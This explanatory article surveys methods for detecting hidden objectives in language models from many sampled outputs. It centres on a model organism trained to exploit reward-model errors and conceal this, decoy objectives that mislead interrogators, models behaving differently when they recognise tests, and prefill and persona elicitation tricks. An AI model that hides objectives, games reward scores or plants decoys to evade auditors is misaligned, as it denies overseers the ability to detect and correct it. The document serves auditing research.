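# Detecting Hidden Objectives in Language Models by Analysing Multiple Sampled Outputs

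## Hidden objectives and why one output may not reveal them

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word-piece. The software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The resulting text is called an output, or completion. Because the picks are random, the same prompt can produce different outputs, and an auditor (the person or AI agent investigating the model) can collect as many as time and money allow. A hidden objective is a goal or preference that shapes a model's outputs and that the model does not disclose. Researchers look for hidden objectives because a model that gives acceptable answers for the wrong reasons will pass the usual safety check, which is to read its answers and judge whether they are acceptable.

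*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) defines objectives by a model's behaviour, without making claims about what goes on inside the network. A model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it across a wide variety of settings, including settings absent from its training. The objective is hidden if the model generally does not disclose it when asked. A model may have several objectives, some of them in conflict. Much of the difficulty of detection follows from this definition, because a single output cannot show whether a model behaves consistently across settings.

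Developers train a chat assistant in two stages. They first pre-train a base model on a very large body of text, and this model will continue any document it receives. They then train it further on example conversations and feedback to produce a post-trained model, which answers as an assistant. Whoever deploys the assistant can also begin the conversation with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the user may not see. An undisclosed preference can come from training or from the system prompt.

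The target model is the model under investigation. The auditor compares its outputs with those of a reference model, which the auditor believes lacks the hidden objective. A model organism is a model that researchers give a known hidden objective so that they can test detection methods on it. In one blind test, Anthropic gave an auditor three models it had trained to sabotage work and two benign baselines, and asked which were which. Black-box access means that the auditor can send prompts and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its internal activations. Auditors outside the company that built a model often have only this access.

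### A model trained to please its graders

Marks and colleagues built their model organism from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Its hidden objective concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common post-training method. A second network, the reward model, imitates human ratings to score the assistant's outputs, and training pushes the assistant towards high scores. Reward models make mistakes, and an assistant with information about those mistakes could come to pursue the score itself, at the expense of the users whose satisfaction it is supposed to measure.

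The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, attributed them to a fictional Oxford study, and had another model write 522,670 documents discussing them: paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs, and webinar transcripts. After training on these documents, the model assigned an average probability of 90% to the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about their content, compared with 42% for the original Haiku. It did not yet exploit the mistakes much, so the researchers trained it on sample answers that exploited 47 of the 52. They then ran reinforcement learning with a reward for each mistake exploited and a heavy penalty for mentioning reward-model errors. The penalty hid the objective. When given prompts designed to elicit a confession, the model discussed the errors in about 40% of its replies before reinforcement learning and in 3% afterwards.

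The researchers used the five remaining errors to test whether the model had acquired an objective or only 47 separate habits. For each error, they measured how often the model exploited it in answers where it could have. For the 47 trained errors, this rate rose from 23% in the original Haiku to 37%. For the five held-out errors, it rose from 17% to 45%, even though the researchers had filtered the training set to remove sample answers where those errors could apply. The filter missed a few, so they also trained a version without any sample answers, and the held-out behaviours still increased. When they left out the synthetic documents instead, the held-out rate ended at only 20%, so the documents account for most of the generalisation.

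### What an auditor sees in one answer

The model described in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, tends to add chocolate to recipes. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when asked about it, replied vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour. Anthropic calls this weird but not malign. The model also often adds a stanza to poems about the poem itself, even to one about the dead of the Spanish Civil War. On health questions, training pushed it away from recommending a doctor. An auditor could not detect this third quirk from any one answer, because many good answers about health don't mention a doctor. The auditor would have to notice that too few answers recommend one across a large sample.

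The original Haiku also puts chocolate in some of its recipes. On average across the held-out errors, a quirk that an auditor sees once is about 2.6 times as likely to come from the trained model as from the original (45% against 17%). That is some evidence, but hardly enough to conclude that a model was trained to have the quirk. The ratio will vary between quirks, and a cheerful closing stanza after a war poem is surely stronger evidence than chocolate in a cake.

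Even a long list of quirks does not identify the objective behind them. Recipes, poems and medical advice have no obvious connection, and Anthropic points out that the 52 behaviours are linked only by the model having learned that reward models score them highly. An auditor who finds this link can predict quirks that no one has yet observed. Collecting examples does not make such predictions possible, nor does it rule out the possibility, raised by Marks and colleagues, that a model could show the same 52 behaviours for some reason other than the pursuit of reward-model scores.

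### Four teams, one of them with outputs only

Marks and colleagues then gave the model to four teams who did not know how it had been trained. The teams were to investigate freely for about a day, then spend up to two days on one named behaviour, the extra stanza in poems. A team succeeded if it traced the behaviour to reward-model errors and listed more than 90% of them. The hours below are the combined time a team's members spent before discovering that the model had learned about the errors.

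| Team | Access | Main route | Researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Internal features | 1.5 | Success |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Catalogue of quirks, prefilled answers, internal features | 31 | Success |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers, then keyword search of the data | 10 | Success |
| 4 | Outputs only | Questioning the model | More than 70 | Failure |

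The features in the table come from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into units. A person can often interpret a unit by reading the training texts that activate it most. For Teams 1 and 2, those texts were the synthetic documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the pre-training texts the teams received. All three successful teams found these documents and could then easily get the full list by searching the data or asking the model.

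Team 3 matters most for detection from outputs because it had the model's weights but never used them. Its members wrote the opening of the model's answer themselves, using a tag for a private scratchpad followed by a remark that the model should remember not to mention something. They then sampled hundreds of continuations and noticed recurring topics, including reward models and an Oxford study. They first found the documents through a luckier search of the data, for a fictional person's name that appeared there because language models reuse a small stock of names. Marks and colleagues judge from the team's discussion that it would have searched for "reward model" next, and that this would have worked at once.

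Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the cause, though it came close at points. When its members asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, the mean answer was 8.5. But they could not rule out that someone had trained each quirk in directly, which the other teams could check against the data.

The researchers included the team to find out whether ordinary interrogation would reveal the hidden objective, and the team's failure shows that it did not. An auditor with black-box access could in principle still have found the evidence in the model's outputs, first by sampling until the Oxford study appeared, as Team 3 did, and then by asking about that study by name, which leads the model to describe the errors in detail. One team is also a very small sample. Team 4 had a day less for the second phase, and a playtester with the same access as Teams 1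 and 2 failed to crack a prototype in nine hours. Anthropic says that access to the data was crucial in this game but advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between the teams.

An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools later succeeded at the 2025 game 13% of the time under realistic conditions, according to *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). *AuditBench* (2026) ran an AI investigator on 56 models with planted behaviours and found that it succeeded most often with black-box tools, particularly those in which a second model writes varied prompts. *AuditBench* also found models trained on synthetic documents easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, so the 2025 model may have been unusually easy to audit by sampling. The 2025 model mentions the reward-model errors in 2.4% of outputs from an empty prompt. Marks, in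 a comment under the forum version of *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, calls this an artifact and expects the rate would have been near zero if the documents had been part of ordinary pre-training. Team 4's result is therefore weak evidence for or against sampling. It is almost no evidence about the value of reading outputs together, because nobody compared that with judging the same outputs one at a time.

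### Three ways to use several outputs

The simplest way to use a set of outputs is to judge each one alone and flag the set if any output is flagged. This suits a model that occasionally reveals something in a single output. Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's side of conversations as well as its own, and in 11 of 900 transcripts the simulated user revealed information about the errors. At that rate, a hundred independent transcripts would include at least one revealing case about 70% of the time. However, each additional transcript adds another chance of a false alarm, and the method finds nothing if each output is innocuous on its own.

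Adding up scores across outputs can help detect a hidden objective even if no single output reveals it. The exploitation rates above are one example. A classifier marks whether a quirk could appear in each answer and whether it did, and the totals are compared with the original Haiku's. Team 4's mean self-rating of 8.5 is a cruder example. But someone must first decide what to score, and no one would count chocolate in recipes without already suspecting a quirk involving it.

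An auditor who does not suspect a particular objective can read the outputs together and look for recurring content, as Team 3 did with its scratchpad continuations. This method is limited by what the auditor notices. When the same team sampled from an empty prompt, a few long texts briefly mentioned the reward-model errors, but the team missed them. Joint analysis means reaching a verdict on the set as a whole, and it includes both adding up evidence across outputs and reading them together.

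### Earlier work on repeated samples

Drawing several outputs to learn what one cannot show is older than the search for hidden objectives. It came out of work on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state made-up facts fluently. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, started from the observation that a model which has learned a fact tends to repeat it, while invented details change from one sample to the next. Their method takes an answer, draws 20 more from the same prompt, and asks a language model whether each of the new samples supports a given sentence of the original. Sentence $i$ then receives the score

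$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n,$$

where $N$ is the number of samples and $x_i^n$ is 0 if sample $n$ supports the sentence, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the reply is unusable. A score near 1 suggests invention.

They tested this on 1,908 hand-labelled sentences from biographical passages by GPT-3. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector catches many errors with few false alarms, was 93.4 for finding false sentences. The best measure based on GPT-3's own word probabilities scored 87.5, and guessing would score 73 because nearly three quarters of the sentences contained errors. Additional samples helped less and less. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human judgements of whole passages only from 78.3 to 76.5. The method needs only text, and *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) still includes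 it as a benchmark.

One difficulty with comparing samples is that the same fact has many wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by sampling ten answers to a question and sorting them into clusters, with two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other. In the version that needs only text, the semantic entropy is

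$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\log p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in cluster $c$. Ten answers with one meaning give zero, and ten with different meanings give the maximum, $\log 10$. Over 30 combinations of task and model, the standard version, which also uses the model's output probabilities, predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.790. (AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Entropy computed over exact wordings managed 0.691.

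Both methods treat disagreement between samples as the warning sign, so they can miss a hidden objective that affects every sample. If the trained Haiku puts chocolate into ten sushi recipes out of ten, the samples agree on the chocolate, and a consistency check would rate it as well grounded. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help when outputs are systematically bad, and they treat separately the cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. A search for a hidden objective looks for agreement instead, often between answers to unrelated prompts, where there is no innocent reason to expect it. Agreement alone proves little, since most assistants are polite in every answer and all of them name Paris as the capital of France. It becomes suspicious when a reference model, given the same prompts, would not have produced it.

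## How evidence adds up over many outputs

To say that a reference model would not have produced an output is to make a claim about probabilities, and the usual measure for such claims is the log-likelihood ratio. Let A be the hypothesis that the target model has some particular hidden objective, and B the hypothesis that it lacks it. For an output $x$, given in reply to a prompt $q$, the ratio is

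$$\Lambda(x) = \log P(x \mid q, A) - \log P(x \mid q, B).$$

A positive value favours A. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a log ratio of 2.3 nats multiplies the odds on A by about ten.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which the two statisticians proved in 1933, explains why this ratio matters. Among all tests with a given false-positive rate, the test that flags whatever has a ratio above some threshold catches the most true cases. The lemma applies to a set of outputs as well as to a single one. If the outputs are independent, the probability of the set is the product of their separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum:

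$$\Lambda(x_1,\dots,x_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Lambda(x_i).$$

When the outputs are independent and the auditor knows the exact probabilities, no way of combining the outputs does better than adding up their ratios.

Suppose a single quirk had the average rates of the held-out reward-model quirks, 45% in the trained Haiku and 17% in the original. An answer with the quirk then adds 0.97 nats of evidence that the trained model wrote it, and an answer without the quirk subtracts 0.41. An auditor who only collects examples of the quirk would ignore the answers without it. If the trained model wrote the answers, the average contribution is +0.21 nats, which is the KL divergence between the two models when only the presence of the quirk is considered. Thirty independent answers would then contribute about 6.4 nats on average, enough to multiply the odds by 570, whereas a single answer with the quirk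 multiplies them by 2.6.

Auditors rarely have the exact probabilities. A black-box interface may not return any, and nobody can say precisely how a model with an unknown objective would write. In practice, auditors add up substitutes, such as another model's probabilities or a judge's ratings. The lemma no longer guarantees that the sum is the best statistic, but the sum still grows predictably.

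### The square root of k

Suppose that a score is normally distributed with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ under both hypotheses, and that its mean is higher by $\delta$ when the model has the hidden objective. Over $k$ independent outputs, the gap between the means of the two sums grows to $k\delta$. Variances also add, so the standard deviation of each sum grows only to $\sqrt{k}\,\sigma$. The AUC is the probability that a sum from the first model exceeds a sum from the second. The difference between the two sums has mean $k\delta$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2k}\,\sigma$, which gives

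$$\mathrm{AUC}(k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{k\delta}{\sqrt{2k}\,\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{k}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}(1))\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second step uses the case $k=1$, in which $\delta/(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma)$ equals $\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}(1))$.

The rule can be checked against *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026), which used a base model to score number sequences from two assistants with different hidden instructions. The AUC was 0.62 from one sequence and 0.96 from 30. The rule predicts 0.95 for 30 sequences, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.62)$ is 0.305, multiplying by $\sqrt{30}$ gives 1.67, and $\Phi(1.67)$ is 0.95. For ten sequences it predicts 0.83, and the published figure is 0.84. The agreement is partly luck, because other random subsets of sequences gave between 0.90 and 0.92 at 30. But in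 two comparisons on ordinary text, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.95 and from 0.65 to 0.98 with 30 answers, as the rule predicts. In a weaker comparison, it rose from 0.54 to 0.82, with an uncertainty of 0.07, above the predicted 0.71.

The table applies the rule to other starting points. All its figures are illustrative arithmetic.

| AUC from 1 output | From 10 | From 30 | From 100 | Outputs needed for 0.95 |
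|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 | about 4,300 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 | about 170 |
| 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.95 | above 0.99 | 29 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 10 |

A signal half as strong takes four times as many outputs to detect. Joint analysis therefore makes a detector useful even if it is only slightly better than chance on single outputs, but the number of outputs needed grows quickly as the objective's signal weakens.

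The AUC measures only how well the sums rank the two models, so it does not show whether a sum can be read as odds. Amram tested this by fitting the true odds to the base model's scores and found that one nat of score typically corresponded to about 0.3 nats of true log odds. A summed score of 10 nats would mean odds of 22,000 to 1 if it were exact, but at that rate it would mean about 20 to 1. Some sums also had an offset, so zero was not the right boundary between the two hypotheses.

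### When more outputs do not help

The square-root rule assumes independent outputs. If the scores of any two outputs in the set have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the sum is $k\sigma^2(1+(k-1)\rho)$ instead of $k\sigma^2$, and the set is worth only

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent outputs. With $\rho = 0.1$, 30 outputs count as about 8. In the example above, the predicted AUC would fall from 0.95 to 0.80. Nor would further sampling repair this, because $k_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, here 10. Correlation can come from a topic that all the prompts share, or from a phrase that the target model uses everywhere and the scorer misreads each time. An auditor can look for it by scoring many sets of outputs from the reference model and checking whether their sums vary more than the square root of $k$ would allow.

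A score that ranks models in the wrong order gets worse with more outputs. If its AUC is below 0.5, then $\Phi^{-1}$ is negative, and multiplying by $\sqrt{k}$ pushes the AUC towards zero. In one of Amram's comparisons, a score meant to detect hidden intentions ranked an assistant with a secret wish to harm the user below one instructed to let its love of owls show. The AUC was 0.35 from one answer, 0.11 from ten and 0.01 from 30. The rule's predictions for ten and 30 answers were almost the same, at 0.11 and 0.02. An auditor without labelled examples would see a strong and stable result that identified the wrong model. Stability over many outputs is evidence that a score measures something, but the auditor needs models with known objectives to find out what it measures.

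### Flagging the set if any output is flagged

Under the any-flag rule, false alarms build up quickly. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of innocent outputs, it will flag at least one in 30 with probability $1-0.95^{30}$, or about 79%. To bring the false-positive rate for the whole set back to 5%, the auditor has to tighten the threshold until the detector wrongly flags only 0.17% of single outputs. (An auditor who checks many candidate patterns on the same outputs has a similar problem and needs a similar correction.)

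The tighter threshold greatly lowers the detection rate when the evidence is weak. An illustrative case is the earlier score with a single-output AUC of 0.62. If that score is normally distributed and the false-positive rate for the set is 5%, the sum of 30 scores would detect the hidden objective 76% of the time, and the any-flag rule would detect it 17% of the time.

The any-flag rule can work better than summing scores if the model occasionally confesses to its hidden objective. A model without one would almost never produce a confession, so the confession's exact log-likelihood ratio would be enormous and would dominate any sum. But an approximate score may rate the confession only slightly above the other outputs, and adding the scores of 29 ordinary outputs would then obscure it. The any-flag rule avoids this problem, as long as the detector almost never mistakes an innocent output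 for a confession.

### How many samples a rare behaviour needs

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of outputs, the probability that $n$ independent samples include at least one case is $1-(1-p)^n$. At a rate of 1%, it takes 299 samples to reach a probability of 95%. One hundred samples would include one case on average, but 37% of the time they would include none.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate of a behaviour when an auditor finds no cases of it. Finding none in 30 outputs rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 9.5%. For larger samples the bound is roughly $3/n$, so finding none in 3,000 outputs rules out rates above about 0.1%. These bounds apply to the prompts the auditor sampled, and they assume that the auditor would have recognised the behaviour.

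*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harmful behaviour a test can miss when it checks only one output per request. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them into complying, and had a judge model rate the replies. When they took only the most probable reply to each request, Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random replies to each, it complied at least once with 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Part of the rise could come from judge errors, because a single wrong flag among 10,000 replies is enough to count a request as harmful compliance. A judge that wrongly flagged, on average, one harmless reply in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the requests even if every reply were harmless.

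Ten thousand replies to every request is too many for routine use. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by importance sampling. They change the target model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version $q$, sample from that, and weight each harmful output by how much likelier or less likely it was under the original model $p$:

$$\hat{P}(\text{harm}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

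where $h$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. The weight is a likelihood ratio again, used here to correct for the biased sampling. The method estimates probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires the model's weights, however, so it is closed to an auditor with black-box access. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They periodically move the sampling budget to partial outputs that seem more likely to end in the rare event. Both methods need a description of the event in advance, which the auditor of a hidden objective may not have.

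### One prompt many times or many prompts once

An auditor who samples 300 outputs may draw them all from one prompt, or one each from 300 prompts. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1% of outputs overall. If every prompt produces it 1% of the time, the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding it with either design. If one prompt in a hundred always produces it and the others never do, the auditor has only a 1% chance of finding it with 300 samples from one randomly chosen prompt, but still about a 95% chance with 300 different prompts. For a fixed average rate, spreading the samples over more prompts never reduces the chance of finding at least one case.

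The same holds for adding up scores. Outputs from one prompt share that prompt's effect on the score, and when we judge the model as a whole, this shared effect acts like the correlation $\rho$ above. Amram avoids it by taking one answer to each of $k$ distinct questions and putting the same questions to both models. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that ten samples from each of five prompts did better than 50 samples from one at detecting changes to commercial models. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the rate of harmful replies by orders of magnitude, so a precise rate for one prompt does little to predict the rate for another.

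The choice of prompts can matter more than their number. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) estimated how differently a hate-speech classifier performed for different social groups. They repeatedly chose the queries with the most remaining uncertainty and reached their target accuracy with 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for ordinary stratified sampling. They knew which quantity they were estimating, so this saving may not carry over to a search without a hypothesis.

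Sampling one prompt repeatedly is still the right choice for some purposes. Without access to the model's probabilities, it is the only way to measure how often that prompt produces a behaviour. It also shows the range of answers that each of two models gives to the same question.

### Testing whether two sets of outputs differ

Unlike the methods so far, a two-sample test does not require any idea of what to score. It takes a set of outputs from each of two models and checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents such a test for customers who pay a company to run an openly published model and want to know whether they are getting it. The company might have fine-tuned the model, or quantized it, which means storing its weights at lower precision, to save money.

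Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the similarity of outputs within each set to the similarity between the sets. If $s(y,y')$ measures how alike two outputs to the same prompt are, and $P$ and $Q$ are the two models, then

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{P,P}[s(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[s(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[s(y,y')].$$

This value is zero for identical models, because outputs from different sets resemble each other as much as outputs from the same set. To judge whether an observed value is too large to be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the outputs between the sets many times and recompute the value each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the observed one.

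The measure of similarity determines what the test can detect. Counting only exact matches would in principle reveal any difference, but a small sample of long texts may contain no two identical outputs. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two outputs have the same word-piece. They tested this on Wikipedia passages, using 25 prompts with an average of ten continuations each. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test detected quantization and watermarking with a median power of 77.4%, where power is the probability of detecting a difference that exists. It was much weaker against the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

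In an experiment more directly relevant to hidden objectives, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code and then tested it on the Wikipedia passages, which are unrelated to code. After one pass through 1,000 training examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. Training on a narrow task can therefore leave traces in outputs on unrelated subjects, where an auditor may find them without knowing the task.

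They then applied the test to 31 commercial services, for less than a dollar per audit, and 11 failed. Some of these differed from the published model as much as a different model would. A failed test is poor evidence of a hidden objective, because quantization, a faulty setting or a harmless round of fine-tuning can also cause a failure. The test would be far more informative with a reference model that differs from the target only in the suspected training, as the original Haiku does from the model organism. For a newly released model, the closest available reference is often its predecessor, which will differ in many other ways.

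Work since then has mostly made such tests cheaper and more sensitive. Chauvin and colleagues search for prompts on which the two most probable first words are almost exactly tied. At the lowest temperature, the setting with the least randomness, even a tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the two words disappears from the samples. With three samples from each of five such prompts, their test reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. A version of the older test reached 0.61 at the same price. Their test also detected a model that had received a single step of fine-tuning, with an AUC of 0.87. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found persistent changes in eight.

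Other successors change what the auditor collects. The rank-based uniformity test, as *DiFR* (2025) describes it, takes one output per prompt from the target and typically 100 from the reference, then checks whether the target's ranks among them are evenly spread. *API-TAIL* (2026) also takes one output per prompt from the target but scores it directly under the reference model, so it doesn't need the 100 reference outputs. If a service reveals its log-probabilities, the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looks for changes using only one word-piece of the reply to one prompt.

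The extra sensitivity is of limited use for finding a hidden objective. The most sensitive prompts are often meaningless strings, so changes in the replies don't show what the model now prefers. A test for change over time also can't detect an objective that the model already had when testing began.

### Forecasting behaviour that has not yet appeared

A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts and then release it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict from the small sample what will happen in the large one. They begin with the elicitation probability of each prompt, the probability $p_i$ that a random output to it shows the behaviour. This number can be informative even when every output the developer has seen is innocent. Over $n$ prompts with one output each, the probability of at least one case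 is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which can be high although no single prompt has a high rate.

Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and a small test set will not include the worst of them. To extrapolate to these prompts, Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ to a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$ and let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions $\log S(\psi)$ is close to a straight line $a\psi+b$ at high scores. They fit this line to the ten highest scores. To forecast the highest probability among $n$ prompts, they set $S=1/n$, which gives $\psi=-(\log n+b)/a$, and convert this score back to a probability.

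The main experiments concerned requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. In forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the predicted probability for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, this figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A second set of experiments is closer to hidden objectives. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, then gave the same model these prompts and asked it two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But the researchers point out that answers to multiple-choice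 questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

Even with forecasting, an auditor who sees only text still needs many samples. Most of these experiments took the probabilities directly from the model. When Jones and colleagues estimated them by sampling instead, they drew at least a million outputs, with 100 or more for each of 10,000 prompts.

They also assumed that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can fail even then, if some kind of prompt is common enough to turn up after release but too rare to appear in the test. The line then describes only the other prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts of replies that begin with an offensive word, using real user prompts marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor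 of about 60 in one case, which they chose because the error was large. A better extrapolation may not help, because if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecast from the common prompts alone can be accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tuned the model itself until the forecast fit, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. A developer can do this before release, but an outside auditor cannot change the model.

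## Choosing prompts and drawing the samples

An outside auditor can still choose the prompts, and joint analysis can find only what those prompts bring out. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) describes a planted preference using two rates. The preference rate is how often the model expresses the preference when a question is on the topic, such as when a model that prefers owls is asked about favourite animals. The leakage rate is how often it does so on unrelated subjects. The paper calls a bias stealthy if the preference rate is higher than in the original model but the leakage rate is not. If no prompt touches the topic of a stealthy bias, even a thousand outputs together give almost no evidence of it.

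Suppose a model recommends Fanta in half of its answers about soft drinks, and one ordinary prompt in a thousand is about soft drinks. An auditor who samples ordinary prompts needs about 6,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one recommendation. Asking only about soft drinks reduces this to five, but the auditor must first think to test that topic.

Talaei and colleagues argue that this limits every method that reads only generated text. The two-sample test on Llama-3 8B is a partial exception, since it used continuations of unrelated Wikipedia passages to detect a change caused by training on computer code. But the test needed the original model for comparison, and its result did not indicate that the training had involved code.

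### Short questions in separate conversations

An auditor who suspects that a model favours something but doesn't know what can ask short questions that prompt it to name things, such as a favourite animal or a drink for a party. The auditor asks each question in a new conversation and, after 15 or 20 answers, looks for an item that recurs. Within a single conversation, the model's earlier replies are part of the input for later ones. Once it has mentioned Fanta, it is more likely to mention it again, and the auditor would count one chance mention several times. Separate conversations come closer to the independent outputs that the square-root rule assumes. They also avoid showing the model a series of questions that looks like an audit.

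Some recurrence is due to chance. Suppose a model with no hidden objective names one of 50 equally likely items in each answer. In 20 answers, at least one item will appear three or more times about 30% of the time, and four or more times about 3% of the time. Real assistants name some items more often than others, which makes recurrence more common even without a hidden objective, so the auditor should put the same questions to a reference model before drawing a conclusion.

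Resetting the conversation hides some behaviours. Those in *AuditBench* include becoming much more peppy as a conversation goes on, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. Twenty questions about favourite things, each asked in a new conversation, would probably reveal neither.

### User turns and prefilled answers

In user-persona sampling, the auditor ends a chat model's prompt with the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model writes what a user might say. This can reveal information that the model has learned to withhold when it answers as the assistant.

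Sampling user turns worked well on the model that favours Anthropic researchers. The simulated users often claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the investigating agent to compare how the model treated users from different AI companies. With a tool that sampled many user turns at once, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely did so with ordinary chat. The second version had learned the behaviour by training on only the assistant's messages in example conversations, so it is somewhat surprising that sampled user turns revealed it.

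Text completion removes the chat format altogether. The model receives a fragment such as "Dear" and continues it as it would any document.

The auditor can also prefill the start of the assistant's answer, as Team 3 did in the 2025 game. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 hidden objectives in its system prompt, told it not to disclose them, and then tried this method. An opening such as "My secret objective is" recovered every detail of the objectives on all four of their tasks. They then gave the model a decoy, an innocent second objective that it could mention if it let slip that it had a secret objective. Recovery of the true details fell by 40–48% on three tasks, and the model mentioned the decoy in 97–100% of interrogations, so more samples would only have made the decoy look better supported.

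A prefill that presupposes a secret could also lead a model that has no secret to invent one. The auditor can check for this by giving the reference model the same prefill. Not every commercial interface accepts prefilled answers, so Li and colleagues could not test the method on OpenAI's models.

### Agents that choose the next prompt

Researchers using a fixed list of prompts cannot follow up on a surprising answer. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool, uses an AI agent to do so. A researcher writes a seed instruction describing a situation for the agent to create. In one example, the target model advises a wealth management firm and finds a file showing that tomorrow's update will make the model favour high-risk investments, to raise the firm's fees. The agent invents the necessary files and tools, plays the user, and reads each reply before deciding what to try next. If the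 target refuses, the agent can roll the conversation back and try another approach.

A second model, the judge, scores the finished transcript on 36 dimensions, including deception of the user and self-preservation. It first extracts quotations and then writes its summary from them, which reduces fabricated details. The judge sees one transcript at a time, so researchers must find patterns across transcripts themselves. Anthropic's researchers read Petri's transcripts of Claude Sonnet 3.7 reporting wrongdoing by fictional employers, identified four factors that might influence this behaviour, and varied them in controlled tests. They also found that models sometimes reported an employer for something harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

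Petri's pilot study ran 111 seed instructions on 14 target models, with five models used as the agent, producing 555 transcripts per target. Anthropic says that current models are not particularly strong at inventing strategies from scratch, and that Petri works best with specific, concrete instructions. This is a serious weakness when the hidden objective is one that nobody has thought of. Talaei and colleagues had to write their own guidelines and scoring dimensions for Petri because the default ones concern harmful behaviour, and even then Petri found their stealthy biases in only about a third of its sessions.

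A model may also recognise an artificial scenario as a test and behave differently. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make scenarios more realistic, as well as 70 new scenarios.

### One investigation or many

*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes three agents that Anthropic built for its own audits before Petri. One writes tests for a named behaviour, and 88% of these tests measured what they were supposed to. Another holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and uncovered seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. The third is the investigator that played the 2025 auditing game.

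A single investigation found the root cause 10–13% of the time, according to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*. When a "super-agent" combined the findings of several investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

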